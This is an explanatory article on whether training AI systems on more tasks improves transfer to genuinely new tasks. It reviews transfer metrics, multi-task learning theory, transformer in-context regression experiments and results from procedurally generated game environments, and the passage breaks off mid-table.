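# Does training on more tasks help AI systems with genuinely new tasks?

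## What transfer means, and how new a task can be

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on how well a system does another. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) traces the idea to psychological studies from 1901. Transfer matters for AI because nobody can train a system on every task it will meet. Developers train on many tasks, count on some of the skill carrying over, and often call the result a general system. Whether adding more tasks makes the skill carry further is an empirical question, and it is harder to pose properly than it looks.

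In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, on 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. In one experiment, they left the Atari game Boxing out of the training to see how well the network would then learn it. Whether the other tasks helped depends on what the network is compared with, whether it may practise Boxing before being tested, and how much Boxing resembles the other tasks.

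### Tasks, environments and training

A *task* is a goal to reach under given rules, such as winning a boxing match or booking the cheapest flight, and a way of scoring success. An *environment* is the setting that fixes those rules by determining what the system observes, which actions it can take, how the world responds and what feedback the system gets. One environment can hold many tasks. For example, a visitor to an airline's website can book, cancel or change seats. A language model's actions might be running code or clicking on a page, and a grader supplies the score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives two examples of graders: a unit test, which checks a program automatically, and a second language model that marks the work against a rubric.

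An agent is a system that acts in an environment, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) does this by trial and error. The agent attempts the task, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Supervised learning, the method used to train Gato, instead teaches the network to predict recorded examples, such as web text or an expert player's moves.

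*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and it uses broad data before anyone has chosen a particular use for the network. *Fine-tuning* continues training the same network on a smaller set of examples for a narrower purpose. Developers of language models often pretrain on text and then apply RL in a range of environments, so "training on more tasks" can refer to either stage.

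The *breadth* of training is the number of tasks or environments in it. *Task diversity* is how much those tasks differ in what they require, so training on a thousand mazes has breadth but very little diversity. *Coverage* is the part of the space of possible tasks that the training tasks span.

### Better than what?

Positive transfer means that training on some tasks makes a system better at another than it would otherwise be. "Otherwise" needs a number:

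*transfer = score on the held-out task after broad training − score of a stated baseline on the same task*

A *held-out task* is one that researchers keep out of training so they can measure this difference. If the difference is below zero, transfer is negative.

In an invented example, a network trains on 600 tasks, practises briefly on a held-out video game and scores 55 out of 100. Comparing that score with three baselines, all networks of the same size, leads to three different conclusions about transfer.

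| Baseline | Baseline's score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training, same brief practice on the game | 30 | +25 |
| Earlier training on other video games only, same brief practice | 60 | −5 |
| A specialist that spends its whole training on the held-out game | 90 | −35 |

Each row compares the same broad network with a different baseline. It did better than an untrained network, so it clearly learned something useful from its 600 tasks. It did slightly worse than a network trained only on video games, so the extra breadth didn't help here. The gap between the broad network and the specialist shows how much performance is lost by using a generalist where a specialist is available. That matters to someone choosing between them, but it reveals little about transfer, since the specialist has had far more practice at the game. Depending on whether they report only the first row or only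 the second, researchers can truthfully claim positive transfer or deny it.

Even the comparison with the video-game network is fair only if both networks trained on the same amount of data. If the 600-task network also trained on ten times as many examples, its score reflects both the wider range of tasks and the extra data. Taylor and Stone describe a related question, which is whether to include the time spent on earlier tasks in the learner's total training time. Most of the work they surveyed left it out.

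Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, put the comparison in formal terms. Let *A* be a learning algorithm, *S* the data from earlier tasks, *T* the data from the target task, and *R* the expected error on the target. Transfer is negative when

*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) > *R*(*A*(∅, *T*)),

that is, when the same algorithm makes more errors with the earlier data than without them. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides. If one compared *A* with the best algorithm anyone could have run on the target data alone, one might blame the earlier data for a weakness of *A*. The verdict also depends on how much target data there is. With no labelled examples of the target, the baseline is close to guessing and transfer is unlikely to come out negative; with plenty of examples, even a slightly different source can do harm. Wang and colleagues' baseline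 matches the untrained network in the table, so a test of breadth needs the video-game network as well.

*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) traces other uses of "negative transfer" across fields: conflict among tasks that a network learns together, losses in either direction when it learns them one after another, and harm that pretraining does to a later fine-tuning task. The first is better called *interference*: a loss on the training tasks themselves when a network learns them jointly instead of separately. For example, in *One Step, One Lead* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, learned mathematics, code, chat and instruction following by RL, once in separate runs and once in a single mixed run. The mixed run did worse on all four subjects, though only a little worse in code. This result doesn't show how either version would do on a fifth subject, since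 joint training could hurt a network on every task it practised and still help it on a task it had never tried.

### With practice or without

*Zero-shot transfer* is performance on a held-out task without further training or demonstrations. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a strict definition in which the agent gets no training in the test environments and no data from them. *Fine-tuning transfer* is how well or how fast a system learns the held-out task with a little further training. The boxing experiment with Gato measured fine-tuning transfer.

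An agent can do poorly on one measure and well on the other. In *Kinetix* (2024), a study of agents in simulated physics puzzles, the broadly trained agent could not solve some held-out hopping and walking levels at first sight, so a zero-shot test alone would have recorded a failure. After limited practice it completed them competently, while an agent trained from scratch could not do so consistently.

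Fine-tuning transfer can be measured in several ways. Taylor and Stone distinguish the score before any practice (the "jumpstart"), the final score, the total reward during learning, the time needed to reach a set score, and a ratio that compares total reward with and without transfer. A method can do better on one measure and worse on another, and each measure has a flaw. The jumpstart doesn't measure learning on the new task, and the time to a set score depends on which score the researcher chooses. The ratio can change even when the agents play exactly as before. If the agent with earlier training collects 1,000 points and the one without collects 500, the ratio is (1,000 − 500) / 500 = 1. If both agents are given 500 free points, it drops to 0.5. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together.

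The *generalization gap*, a popular metric, is an agent's score on training levels minus its score on test levels. It doesn't measure transfer, because even an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

### Four steps of novelty

"Generalizes to new tasks" can describe very different achievements. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, cite one household agent that earned the description by handling objects in various indoor rooms and another that earned it by navigating both indoors and outdoors. They propose to sort tests by what changes: the wording of the instruction, the task, the environment or the domain. With the first of these widened from wording to any new instance of a task, the scale fits game-playing agents too:

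- A *new instance* is another level of a known task. Procgen, a set of video games, has a program that generates the levels, and researchers commonly train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range.
- A *new task* is another goal under known rules. An agent that has learned to tidy a simulated kitchen now has to cook a meal there, using the same commands.
- A *new environment* has other rules or another interface. An agent that trained on American Airlines' website has to book a flight with Delta, where the goal is familiar and the pages and menus are not.
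- A *new domain* is another field or modality. An agent that learned online shopping faces problems in mathematics, or a model that learned from text has to steer a robot arm.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues present their dimensions as increasingly difficult. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the scale orders tests by how much changes, not by how hard they are. An agent that copes with a simple new game may well fail on an unseen level of a hard puzzle.

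Studies also draw the borders differently. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives shopping on Amazon versus eBay as an example of staying within a domain, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues call a move between two airlines' websites a change of environment, though the two moves are much alike. Readers therefore can't rely on a study's label alone and have to check whether the starting position, the goal, the interface, or the whole field changed.

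### More attempts, more tasks or more worlds

Descriptions of training are loose in the same way. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people call "environment scaling". *Trajectory scaling* collects more or better records of attempts at the same tasks under the same rules. *Task scaling* adds goals, constraints or starting conditions but keeps the rules fixed. *Environment scaling*, in the paper's stricter sense, adds new sets of rules, which change the available actions, the behaviour of the world, the observations or the feedback.

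Zhang, Kong and colleagues count an environment as new only if it behaves differently for the agent. Two simulators that run on different code are the same environment if they return the same observations and feedback, with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. A new environment must also be reusable. If a generator produces a website and checks only the paths that particular tasks need, their definition classes the work as task scaling.

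On the four-step scale, task scaling covers both new instances and new tasks, because a task includes both its starting conditions and its goals. Environment scaling provides new environments. Dividing scaling into tasks and environments leaves no separate category for a new domain, which would be a set of rules very different from the others.

The case for adding environments instead of tasks rests on what training optimizes. Let *V*(*E*) be an agent's average score over the tasks in environment *E*. Adding tasks inside a single environment *E*₀ raises *V*(*E*₀), but a general agent needs a high average of *V*(*E*) over many environments, which raising *V*(*E*₀) doesn't guarantee. This argument is correct, but it shows only that a gap can exist between performance in *E*₀ and performance elsewhere. If the environments have enough in common, an agent trained hard in one may also do well in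 the others, and only experiments can measure the gap. Zhang, Kong and colleagues also concede that adding tasks may provide most of the practical benefit where an agent will always work through the same stable interface.

### Why one step does not establish the next

Suppose an agent learns to shop on a website where the "Buy" button is always at the bottom right. It may have learned to read buttons, or only to click at the bottom right. Testing it with new products won't show which, however many tests are run, because both habits succeed every time, but a single test on another shop's website might.

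Unseen levels of a known game usually come from the same distribution as the training levels, so success on a large sample of levels is evidence about the rest. But a new environment does not come from that distribution. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can easily construct problems in which generalization to new settings is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. Expecting success in a new setting therefore requires a further assumption about what it shares with the old ones.

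In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses *local generalization* to mean handling new samples from a known distribution, such as unseen levels of games like CoinRun. *Broad generalization* is competence across a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. *Extreme generalization* is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet also distinguishes between what is new to the system and what is new to its developers, who may know a benchmark well and pick training data to suit it even if the system has never seen it. These distinctions matter in current work, where Liu and colleagues note that much of the reported evidence for generalization from RL in language models concerns held-out cases close to the training tasks.

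### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can show how many training tasks are enough for success on a new one. But they have to assume something about how the new task relates to the training tasks, often that both come from the same distribution, and they cannot show that real tasks meet this assumption. In experiments on synthetic problems, researchers can vary the number of tasks separately from their diversity and see which of the two improves performance on new tasks. Because the problems are artificial and the networks tend to be small, the results may not hold for large systems.

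When agents learn by RL in games and simulators from random starting weights, researchers know everything that went into the training, so they can be sure that it didn't include a held-out task. Many tests of these agents cover only new instances or new tasks within one simulated world. Models that learn text, images and actions together can be tested in new domains, but the comparison is harder to interpret because adding a modality usually also changes the amount and quality of the data.

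Pretraining has already exposed language agents to much of what people have written, perhaps including descriptions of the held-out task. Experiments on them can measure what additional environments contribute to an already broad model, but not what breadth does from the start. Deployed frontier models have the broadest training and meet the most varied requests, so they are the closest to the case people care about. But developers disclose little about the training data, and outsiders have no otherwise identical model with narrower training to compare. When a frontier model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, the cause may be breadth, scale, or a similar example in the training data.

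## What theory guarantees, and what transformers do on regression tasks

Much of the theory of transfer assumes that old and new tasks share a *representation*, a way of turning raw input into a smaller set of useful features. The pixels of a photograph, for example, might become edges, textures and shapes. If many tasks depend on the same features, a system can learn those features from all the tasks together. Then, for a new task, it only has to learn how to combine them.

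### Learning the shared part once

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) works out how much data this saves. In its setting, the correct answer for task *j* is *f*ⱼ(*h*(*x*)) plus noise, where *x* is the input, *h* is the representation common to all tasks, and *f*ⱼ is a simpler function specific to task *j*. The system first fits *h*, along with a separate *f* for each of *t* training tasks, using *n* examples per task. It then keeps *h* fixed and fits a new *f* from *m* examples of the new task. The theorem therefore concerns fine-tuning transfer, not zero-shot transfer.

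Let *C*(*H*) be the complexity of the set of representations that the system can choose from, and *C*(*F*) the complexity of the set of task functions. Complexity is, very roughly, the number of adjustable parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error on the new task, beyond what even a perfect predictor would make, is at most

(1/*ν*) · √[(*C*(*H*) + *t* *C*(*F*)) / (*nt*)] + √[*C*(*F*) / *m*]

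The first term is the error from learning the representation. The *nt* training examples are used to learn one *h* and a separate *f* for each of the *t* tasks, which gives *C*(*H*) + *tC*(*F*). The second term is the error from learning the new task's *f* from its *m* examples, which depends on *C*(*F*) but not *C*(*H*). A system that started the new task from nothing would have to learn both functions from those *m* examples, with an error of about √[(*C*(*H*) + *C*(*F*)) / *m*]. If the representation has 10,000 parameters and each task function has 10, the number of new examples needed is proportional to 10 with a good representation and to 10,010 without one.

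Adding tasks improves the bound only up to a point. The fraction under the first root equals *C*(*H*)/(*nt*) + *C*(*F*)/*n*, and adding tasks shrinks only the *C*(*H*) term. When each task has few examples, the *C*(*F*) term stays large, so adding tasks soon stops improving the bound.

Guarantees of this type go back to Jonathan Baxter's work in 2000. He assumed that old and new tasks come from the same distribution, so a large enough sample of tasks is representative. Tripuraneni and colleagues replaced that assumption with a condition on the training tasks themselves, which they call diversity and measure with *ν* in the formula.

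The condition compares two kinds of damage that a flawed representation can do. One is the extra error it causes on the training tasks, averaged over all of them. The other is the extra error it causes on the worst new task that might come along. The training tasks are diverse, with constant *ν*, if for every possible representation

*worst error on a new task* ≤ (*average error on the training tasks*) / *ν* + *ε*,

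where *ε* is a small allowance. When *ν* is large, any flaw that would hurt a new task also shows up in training. When *ν* is close to zero, a representation can look almost perfect in training and still fail on the next task.

### A thousand tasks that guarantee less than two

When the task functions are linear, each task is a list of weights, one for each feature. If these lists are the rows of a matrix *A*, then *ν* is, up to a constant, the smallest eigenvalue of *A*ᵀ*A*/*t*. This eigenvalue is the tasks' average squared weight in the direction where that average is smallest.

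Suppose there are two features, colour and shape. A thousand tasks depend only on colour, with weights (1, 0), and one depends only on shape, with weights (0, 1). The matrix *A*ᵀ*A*/1001 is diagonal with entries 1000/1001 and 1/1001, so its smallest eigenvalue is 1/1001. With only two tasks, one for colour and one for shape, both diagonal entries are 1/2, so the smallest eigenvalue is 1/2.

Suppose a representation captures colour perfectly but loses all information about shape, and that this loss causes an error of 1 on any task that needs shape. The average error over the 1,001 tasks is 1/1001, which noise in the data could easily hide, while the average over the two tasks is 1/2, which would be easy to notice. In both cases, the error on a new task about shape is 1.

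With the same number of examples per task, the larger set also has about 500 times as much data, but that doesn't make up for the difference. The first term of the bound is still at least 22 times larger for the 1,001 tasks than for the two, and up to 500 times larger if *C*(*F*) dominates.

This guarantee only sets an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be lower. The larger set contains the smaller one, so a developer could recover the better guarantee by discarding 999 of the colour tasks or giving the shape task more weight. The extra tasks don't remove information, but they dilute it in an average that counts every task equally. This is one reason to discount similar tasks when counting them.

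### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem requires that the same representation fit the new task and that inputs for all tasks come from the same distribution. An unfamiliar interface or a new domain would usually violate the second requirement and might violate the first.

The diversity condition is also much easier to satisfy when the task functions are simple. Xu and Tewari (2021) showed in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* that linear task functions with *d* features require at least *d* training tasks. If each task function is instead a small neural network with one layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero), the number grows as 2*ᵈ*. That is around a thousand tasks for 10 features and a billion for 30. If task functions can differ arbitrarily from one another, the condition holds only when the new task is identical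 to one of the training tasks.

Some of their other results are more encouraging. If the training tasks are linear and diverse, the guarantee extends to new tasks that need a deeper network on top of the representation, so simple training tasks can support complicated new ones. A single task with many outputs, such as sorting images into many categories, can count as many tasks, so the number of tasks in a training set depends partly on how you count them.

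*Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning* (Kausthubh and Bharadwaj, 2025) derives a similar result for agents that learn from recorded experience to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. When *T* tasks with *n* records each are pooled, the error in fitting these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nT*), and a new task can reuse the shared features. But all the tasks must have the same possible states and actions, the value of every action must be a linear function of the shared features, and the recorded data must cover the situations the agent might get into. Thin coverage multiplies the errors, and they build up over an episode.

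### How many regression tasks a transformer needs

The theorems describe a system whose designers separated the shared part from the task-specific part, but a language model has no such division. It is usually a *transformer*, a type of neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence. It can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This ability, called *in-context learning*, falls between zero-shot and fine-tuning transfer.

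Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the effect of training on more tasks, using problems simple enough for them to calculate the best possible answer. Each task is a hidden vector *w* of eight numbers. Each input *x* is a vector of eight random numbers, and the output is *y* = *w*·*x* plus noise with variance *σ*² = 0.25. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs, each followed by its output, and has to predict every output before seeing it. To do well, it must work out *w* from the examples.

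The experimenters drew *M* vectors from a normal distribution as the fixed set of training tasks. Each training sequence used one of these vectors with fresh inputs and noise, so the network saw new examples of the same tasks throughout training. They then tested the network on both the training vectors and new ones from the same distribution. They kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million as they varied *M*, which separated the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data.

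They compared the network with two ideal estimators. The first knows the *M* training vectors and nothing else. It checks how well each one explains the examples so far and takes a weighted average:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, with *p*ᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ)² / 2*σ*²)

This memorizing estimator is the best possible on the training tasks. The other is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that treats every vector as possible and merely favours small ones:

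*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

Here *X* contains the inputs seen so far, *y* contains the outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best possible method for new vectors drawn from the normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing estimator, excellent on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find out whether there was a real boundary in this gradual change, Raventós and colleagues trained longer on the same tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), longer training made the network more specialized in its training tasks, as one would expect, but above the threshold it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences per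 step.

The training vectors' coverage of the space does not alone explain the network's success. At the threshold, the memorizing estimator was far worse than ridge regression on new tasks. It remained worse than the transformer even when the experimenters blurred each memorized vector into a cloud, using the best possible amount of blurring. They also tested vectors halfway between two training vectors, far from any vector seen in training. On these, the network failed as the memorizing estimator did when trained on 32 tasks, but matched ridge regression when trained on 2¹⁵.

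The threshold varied with network size, weight decay and dimension. A smaller transformer, with half as many layers, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the larger transformer made no difference. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Increasing the dimension from 8 to 16 to 32 raised the threshold from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks, which is modest because the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

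Raventós and colleagues call *M* "task diversity", but it counts the tasks and doesn't measure how different they are. They also describe the test vectors as fundamentally new tasks. These vectors are new in the sense that training need not include anything like them, but they come from the same generator as the training vectors, so the test is closer to an unseen level of a known game than to a new game.

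### How widely the tasks must be spread

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, drew training and test tasks from different distributions. Their tasks are again linear, but each task's vector has ten numbers and length 1, so it is a point on a sphere. The training vectors all lay within some angle of a chosen pole, in a region called a cap. A cap of 90 degrees is half the sphere, and one of 180 degrees is all of it. They trained twelve transformers, on caps from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested each in narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole. They drew a new vector for every training sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited and only their spread varied.

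Transformers trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it, although some of the skill carried over from 45 degrees up. With caps wider than about 120 degrees, they did equally well everywhere on the sphere, including regions from which they had never seen a task. With noise added to the outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a 120-degree cap already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a 135-degree cap covers more than 99%. The transformers therefore generalized to a small missing region, though parts of it are far from any training vector. In three dimensions, a 120-degree cap leaves out a quarter of the surface, yet the change came at around the same angle. It also came at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers. The angle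 therefore seems to matter more than the share of the space that training covers, and nobody has yet derived it from theory.

The experimenters then varied number and spread together, training 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every size. Counting an error below a fixed cut-off as success, they found three regimes:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside the cap |
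|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A large number of tasks did not make up for a narrow cap, and a wide cap with only a few tasks gave poor results even inside the cap. The boundaries between the regimes run diagonally, so the number of tasks needed depends on how widely they are spread.

Some of these networks succeeded with 2,048 tasks or fewer, far below the 16,384 in the earlier experiment. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Goddard and colleagues tested whether the error fell below a cut-off, while Raventós and colleagues tested which way further training pushed the network. The networks and training schedules also differed. Because of these differences, neither figure can be carried over to another system.

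### Why the best learner for the training tasks fails elsewhere

In both experiments, the transformer did better on new tasks than the method that is provably best on the training tasks. That method is Bayesian. It gives each possible vector a starting probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by how well the vector explains the examples:

*p*(*w* | *examples*) ∝ *p*(*w*) · *p*(*examples* | *w*)

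If the training tasks never include a certain vector, this learner gives it a prior probability of zero, and no evidence in the prompt can raise that probability. Goddard and colleagues reason that when the true vector lies outside a cap, the learner can at best pick the nearest vector inside it. For a 120-degree cap and a task at the opposite pole, the nearest vector is 60 degrees away. Predicting with it gives an average squared error of 1, which is no better than answering zero every time.

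The transformer avoids this because it fits the training tasks imperfectly. Above the threshold, its error on those tasks is higher than the memorizing estimator's, and longer training brings it closer to ridge regression instead of closing that gap. Training rewards only accuracy on the training tasks, so the transformer's success on other tasks is a side effect of how it learns.

On tasks from inside a narrow cap, the specialized transformers beat ordinary least squares, the textbook method, when the prompt held only a few examples. Least squares needs ten examples to determine ten unknown numbers, but a network that has learned roughly where the vector of those numbers lies can make a good guess after two or three. Someone who knows which tasks a system will face may well prefer a specialized one.

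### What sets the threshold

A more recent paper, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), explains the threshold by how fast and how much a network can memorize. It uses a different problem, in which each task is a Markov chain, a system that jumps among ten states with fixed probabilities. The transformer has to predict the next state. It can use a general method, counting how often each state followed the current one in the prompt, or it can identify which of the *K* training chains produced the prompt and use the probabilities it memorized for that chain. The paper traces the two methods to separate circuits inside a two-layer network.

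The outcome depended on two boundaries. The lower one, at about 94 chains, arises because memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while the counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many there are. Below the boundary, the network memorizes the chains first and the counting circuit never develops. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. When they slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the boundary rose about tenfold.

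The upper boundary, estimated at 7,000 chains, reflects the limits of the network's memory. Between the two boundaries, the network first learns the general method and then, with more training, replaces it with memorization. Above the upper boundary, there are too many chains to memorize, so the network keeps the general method. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the switch takes too long to observe near the boundary. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorized, was about 5,000.

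The regression experiments show a similar pattern. Below their threshold, the small transformers of Raventós and colleagues became more like ridge regression early in training and then less like it. This reversal came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to the square root of *M*. Above the threshold, the networks never reversed, even after training four times as long. The threshold looks like the memory limit, which would explain why it rose when the small network was enlarged. If so, a larger network needs more tasks before it stops memorizing them. Below the limit, whether a network can handle new tasks may depend on when its developers stop training.

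*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a theory of topic models, where each task is a topic that determines how often each word occurs in a document. With enough topics, the network learns the general solution first, keeps it for a period that grows with the number of topics, and then replaces it with the specialized one. In the theory, the specialized solution's extra error is about *DK*/(2*NT*) for *D* topics, a vocabulary of *K* words and *N* documents of *T* words each. Doubling the number of topics therefore doubles the data needed to keep that error the same.

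*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training equations exactly for *linear attention*, a single simplified transformer layer. In the paper's main simplification, the layer has *D*² weights for inputs with *D* dimensions, and each training example constrains one combination of them. With fewer than *D*² examples, training leaves some combinations undetermined. This resembles the colour and shape example, except that here the neglected direction gets no data at all. For eight dimensions, *D*² is only 64, so the simplified layer doesn't reproduce the numbers found in full transformers. Every example in this model also comes with its own task, so the effect of more tasks can't be separated from the effect of more data.

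The basic pattern does appear in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing across several kinds of problem and many experimental conditions. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends it to outputs that depend on a curve applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. In that setting, going from 24 to 192 tasks with a fixed total of 1.2 million prompts narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A learner with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks, while one that could adapt its features mostly improved on the new tasks. How much accuracy is lost on the training tasks by adding more of them therefore depends partly on the learner.

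### New tasks that stay out of reach

Other theoretical work concerns which new tasks a given training set can support. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise answer for linear attention, which depends on the *span* of the training tasks, meaning every task that can be made by scaling and adding their vectors. If some training tasks depend only on the first input and others only on the second, the span includes tasks that mix the two inputs, even if no training task did, but not tasks that depend on a third input.

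With long enough prompts, the trained layer's error on every task in the span falls to the noise level. If the test tasks tilt out of the span by an angle *θ*, the error is *q* sin²*θ* plus the noise, where *q* is the number of dimensions in the span. The layer loses a share sin²*θ* of the signal, which is a quarter at 30 degrees and all of it at 90, and longer prompts don't reduce this loss. A six-layer transformer behaved the same way in experiments.

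Kwon and colleagues suggest that this explains the apparent successes outside the training distribution, because the new tasks were already in the span of the training tasks. It can't fully explain the spherical cap results. Even a 15-degree cap contains ten independent vectors and so spans the entire space, yet transformers trained on one failed outside it. The eigenvalue measure doesn't explain these results either. A vector and its opposite contribute equally to *A*ᵀ*A*, so half a sphere gets the same score as the whole sphere, but transformers trained on one half still did worse on the other. Training on tasks that span the space appears to be necessary for these networks to generalize, but not sufficient.

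More tasks can also do harm. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of linear attention when the training tasks favour some directions over others. The error depends on the number of tasks relative to the dimension and on how well the training and test tasks align. With good alignment, the error falls steadily as the number of training tasks grows, but with poor alignment it can fall and then rise, or rise from the start. A plausible reason is that with more tasks the network estimates more exactly which directions are common, and gives less weight to the rest. The paper's measure of alignment also predicted how well full transformers did on regression.

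The main transformer experiments on regression are all limited to test tasks that are linear functions, presented in the same format and with the same kind of inputs as in training. On the scale of novelty, these are at most new tasks under known rules. Goddard and colleagues also tried two other cases. In a yes-or-no version of the problem, the change came at about 135 degrees. When the tasks were tiny neural networks with three inputs and twelve parameters, it came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the parameters were drawn. Both tests are small, and their new tasks have the same form as the training tasks.

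Transformers often fail when the changes are larger. Goddard and colleagues point to experiments by others in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, or when the test vectors were perpendicular to all the training vectors, as the sin²*θ* formula would predict. They suspect that transformers failed on changed inputs because the training data were too uniform, and performance improved, though noisily, when they varied the inputs more. But when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, transformers largely failed even after training on a diverse set of tasks.

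## Agents trained in many versions of one world

The regression experiments tested prediction on very simple tasks. An agent in a game also has to act, and its training data depend on how well it already plays, because an agent that dies at the first obstacle never sees the second. If a program generates the levels, researchers can still set the exact number of training tasks. They can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 100,000, give both the same amount of practice, and test them on levels that neither has seen.

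### How many levels a game needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, however many levels its training set held. The deeper of two networks got these results:

| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
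|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |

The shallower network also improved on new levels, from 67% to 88%, but its success on the training levels fell from 99% to 89%. This drop is a form of interference, which the deeper network almost entirely avoided. The scores can't show whether either network learned to seek the coin or simply to head right, because the coin is always at the far right and both behaviors would score equally well.

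Other games need many more levels. In a maze game from the same study, the agent sees only the cells around it. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only with training on about 128,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, with a separate agent for each game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, the opposite of interference. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of levels, which works as a curriculum if skills from some levels carry over to others.

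The researchers also trained agents that always met the levels in the same order. In most games these agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The pattern is similar in games with several players. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 levels of four games, including a cooking game and Capture the Flag. The gap between the agents' scores on training levels and on new ones approached zero at around 1,000 training levels. The agents trained until their scores stopped improving, so those given more levels may also have had more practice.

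In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues rated the agents with the Elo system used in chess. On new levels, the rating rose with every increase in the training set, from 258 for agents trained on one level to 1,369 for those trained on 10,000. On a level that all the agents had practised, the rating peaked at 1,245 for agents trained on 100 levels and fell to 1,124 for those trained on 10,000.

Like the regression threshold, these level counts don't carry over to other games or networks. McKee and colleagues also warn that the number of unique levels is only a proxy for diversity, because levels can differ in ways that are irrelevant to the agent.

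### New games from familiar parts

The goal in every CoinRun level is to reach the coin. To test agents on new goals, researchers at DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, coloured objects and other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how XLand builds goals from simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. In hide and seek, for example, one player earns reward for seeing the other, who earns reward for staying out of sight. With about 200 such relations, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

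The agent trained on 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues kept the test games and worlds out of training, then tested the agent on 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each with seven different kinds of co-player. The agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This standard is easy to meet, since one rewarded moment in a two-minute episode is enough. A harder test used 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, including versions of Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. The agent averaged 585 points on these tasks, compared with the 900 it would score by earning reward at every moment of the episode.

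Stooke and colleagues also measured fine-tuning transfer on a selection of the hand-made tasks. As a share of the 900-point ceiling, the average scores were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No earlier training, 30 minutes of practice | 9% |
| XLand training, no practice | 39% |
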